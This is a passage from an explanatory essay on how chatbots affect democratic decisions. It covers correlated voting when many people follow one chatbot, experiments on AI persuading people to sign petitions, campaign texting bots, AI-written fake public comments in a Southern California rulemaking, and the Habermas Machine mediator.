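| 50 of 1,001 | 99.3% |
| 100 of 1,001 | 94% |
| 200 of 1,001 | 90% |
| All | 90% |

When all 1,001 people judge independently, about 551 are right and 450 wrong on average, a lead of about 100. If 100 of them instead follow a mistaken chatbot, about 496 of the other 901 are right and 405 wrong, so the wrong answer wins by about 505 votes to 496. The gardener should therefore follow the chatbot when she chooses what to spray at home, but the council's vote may be more accurate if she judges for herself.

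Real voters are not independent, and they may be right less than 55% of the time on a technical question. In either case, shared reliance on a chatbot can help. If each resident were right 52% of the time and voted independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, the same as the chatbot. Below 52%, residents would do better to follow the chatbot. They would also do better if the chatbot replaced a less accurate shared source. If 200 residents now follow a newspaper that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time, and switching those 200 to the chatbot raises this to 90%.

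A majority of residents is more likely to be right if residents use several chatbots that make different mistakes. If a third of the residents follow each of three independent chatbots, and each chatbot is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If the three chatbots always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 90% of the time.

Shared reliance on a chatbot does the most harm when residents have useful knowledge that their votes would otherwise have combined, or when an operator chooses which side the chatbot takes. In the example, if 200 residents always followed the chatbot, its operator could decide the vote almost every time. Experiments suggest that few people follow chatbots this faithfully on policy, but when the majority is narrow, even a few people making the same error could change the result.

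Institutions can have the same problem. Mansbridge and colleagues, in the same book as Christiano's chapter, argue that one part of a democracy can often correct another's mistakes, as when journalists or patients challenge a medical establishment. This correction fails when the parts are too closely tied. If the council's staff, the local newspaper and the residents all rely on one model, they could all miss the same mistake.

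### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

Public decisions also depend on who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign, while a control group had a neutral chat. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

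The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence per person.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signatures the least of the eight strategies (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act did better (21.2 points), and a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies did best (23.7 points).

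These correlations are weak evidence, because there were few versions to compare and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. The differences by prior support are more informative. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among existing supporters. The AI seems to have got signatures mainly by prompting supporters to act.

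Human canvassers do this too, and supporters are entitled to sign. But it affects what officials can learn from a petition. If the second experiment's result held for the weedkiller, an AI that talked to 1,000 residents would add about 200 signatures, and many of the signers would not have learned anything or changed their minds. A councillor might wrongly conclude from the longer list that more people had come to oppose the product. The effect would probably be smaller outside a paid survey, and signing a petition is easier than attending a meeting.

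### Chatbots that text voters

Before the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It reports that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted.

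The companies behind campaign chatbots present them as a way to listen to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations a day and record what people care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, is "personally pretty against AI" but uses them because he wanted voters to feel heard. In Christiano's terms, such chatbots could help citizens communicate their aims to parties.

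Candidates' chatbots are less useful for questions about how to achieve a policy goal. Deseret News (2026) reports that another company, Convos, trains its chatbots entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Its co-founder, Tom Carroll, calls the product "just as much a tool for the voter". That may be true for voters who want to know where a candidate stands on the weedkiller, but the chatbot is a poor guide to whether the candidate is right.

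Some campaigns also use AI to predict what voters think. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans poll AI agents designed to resemble the voters in an area. This is faster and cheaper than an ordinary poll. But a simulated gardener can't report a rash that nobody has yet linked to the spray, and Christiano values citizens' experience partly because it can reveal problems like this that experts have missed.

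Many people dislike the idea of political outreach by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK imagined hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The contact came from either a person or a chatbot and was meant either to inform or to persuade, with both assigned at random. On seven-point scales, people rated contact from a chatbot as less acceptable than contact from a person (by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK), and they thought worse of the organisation behind it (by 0.55 and 0.48). An intention to persuade increased people's sense that their freedom was under threat more than the use of AI did.

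Yet people were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a person. In the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, so it might draw in some people who would otherwise stay silent. A vendor interviewed in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* says some voters engage more when they know they are texting an AI, though this is an anecdote from someone who sells the product.

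Participants in this experiment imagined the contact and knew when it involved an AI, but real voters may not know. NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, and that New Jersey may introduce its own disclosure rule. Elsewhere, a campaign could avoid the damage to its reputation by not mentioning the AI, as long as nobody finds out.

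### AI-written comments on technical rules

Officials also hear from the public through formal consultations, where one sender can pretend to be many people, even without AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about US internet rules were fake. Language models make fakes harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, sent about a thousand computer-written comments to a federal consultation on health coverage in Idaho and then withdrew them. People shown a mixture of these and real comments did no better than guessing at telling them apart.

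In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency rejected rules meant to phase out gas-fired water heaters and furnaces, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that these comments came from CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the agency considered the number of comments unusually high and that Klink had industry ties.

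It is unclear how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. When agency staff contacted some of the people named on them, at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to advocates quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). This suggests that some of the comments were not genuine. But advocacy groups have long given real supporters letters to sign, and some of the comments may be a newer form of this practice.

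It is also unclear whether the comments decided the outcome. The vote was 7 to 5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members were concerned about the electric grid and about costs to property owners and manufacturers. They could have had these concerns without reading the comments.

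Christiano's distinction between aims and means suggests how officials should treat large numbers of comments. The claim that the grid can't cope is about means. Officials need evidence for it, and 20,000 copies provide no more evidence than one. A resident who writes that she can't afford a new heater is telling officials about her interests, and they need to know how many others are in the same position. Fake senders therefore do the most damage to the information that only residents can supply. A random survey or a deliberative poll avoids this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask.

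### AI as a mediator

AI can also help groups find common ground. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*. Members of small British groups each wrote their opinion on a divisive question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards.

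People whose views have moved closer together may be no better informed. The system chose statements by predicted approval, regardless of accuracy. Residents who disagree about whether the weedkiller causes cancer might all approve a statement that the council should wait for more research, even if good research already exists. A statement that everyone can accept may be just what people need when they disagree about aims, but agreement about a fact is an improvement only if it brings them closer to the truth. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to test participants' knowledge before and after, as Luskin and colleagues did in Manchester.

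People might learn more from an AI that challenges them than from one that looks for agreement among them. In the experiment with COVID-19 claims, judges became more accurate after two AIs argued opposite sides, though the judges were deciding alone and not trying to reach a common position.

People may also be reluctant to join a discussion run by an AI. In 2025 research by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people were less willing to take part in a deliberation, and expected it to be worse, if an AI rather than a person would run it. These were first impressions, and people who have been through such a discussion may judge it differently.

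### Who gains influence

One forecast is that persuasive AI will concentrate power among the people who own it or can afford the best systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the side with the most powerful AI could beat rivals with a stronger case. In their contests between AI and human persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

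Mansbridge and colleagues describe how wealth can bias which reasons people hear, through campaign donations, media ownership and research funding all at once. A popular chatbot could become another such channel. Millions of people already bring it their questions, which gives its owner an advantage that a campaign can't easily buy.

The opposite forecast is that AI will help groups that could never afford lobbyists. Christiano discusses the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that most citizens stay ignorant of policy because learning about it takes effort and a single vote rarely matters. A chatbot reduces that effort. For example, it could explain a study to a residents' group that has no money for a toxicologist, and help the group draft a technical objection. Christiano says that experts serve everyone well only if every part of society has some of them on its side, and admits that this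 is not the case today. Campaigns with few volunteers could benefit too. Carroll told NPR that his company's chatbots reply within 30 seconds, in any language.

The evidence so far suggests that the ability to persuade will spread more evenly than the ability to reach people. In the 2025 British experiments, researchers trained a small open model to be at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive chatbots, neither gains an advantage from them, and the outcome depends more on how many people each side can reach. Reaching people still costs money because very few respond to an invitation to chat. In a dispute over weedkiller, for example, the manufacturer could text every household in the county, while the residents' group might be able to text only one street.

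Factors other than money also affect who uses the technology. Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones, and a Republican strategist told NPR that this may be because Democrats are more concerned about AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Public dislike of AI outreach could also hurt poorer groups more, because a rich campaign can afford to send a person instead.

Weaker groups may have the most to gain in technical consultations, where they don't have to compete for the public's attention. If officials read every submission, a residents' group with one well-argued comment can put its case to them as easily as a manufacturer can. But if so many generated comments arrive that officials count them instead of reading them, whoever can send the most regains the advantage.
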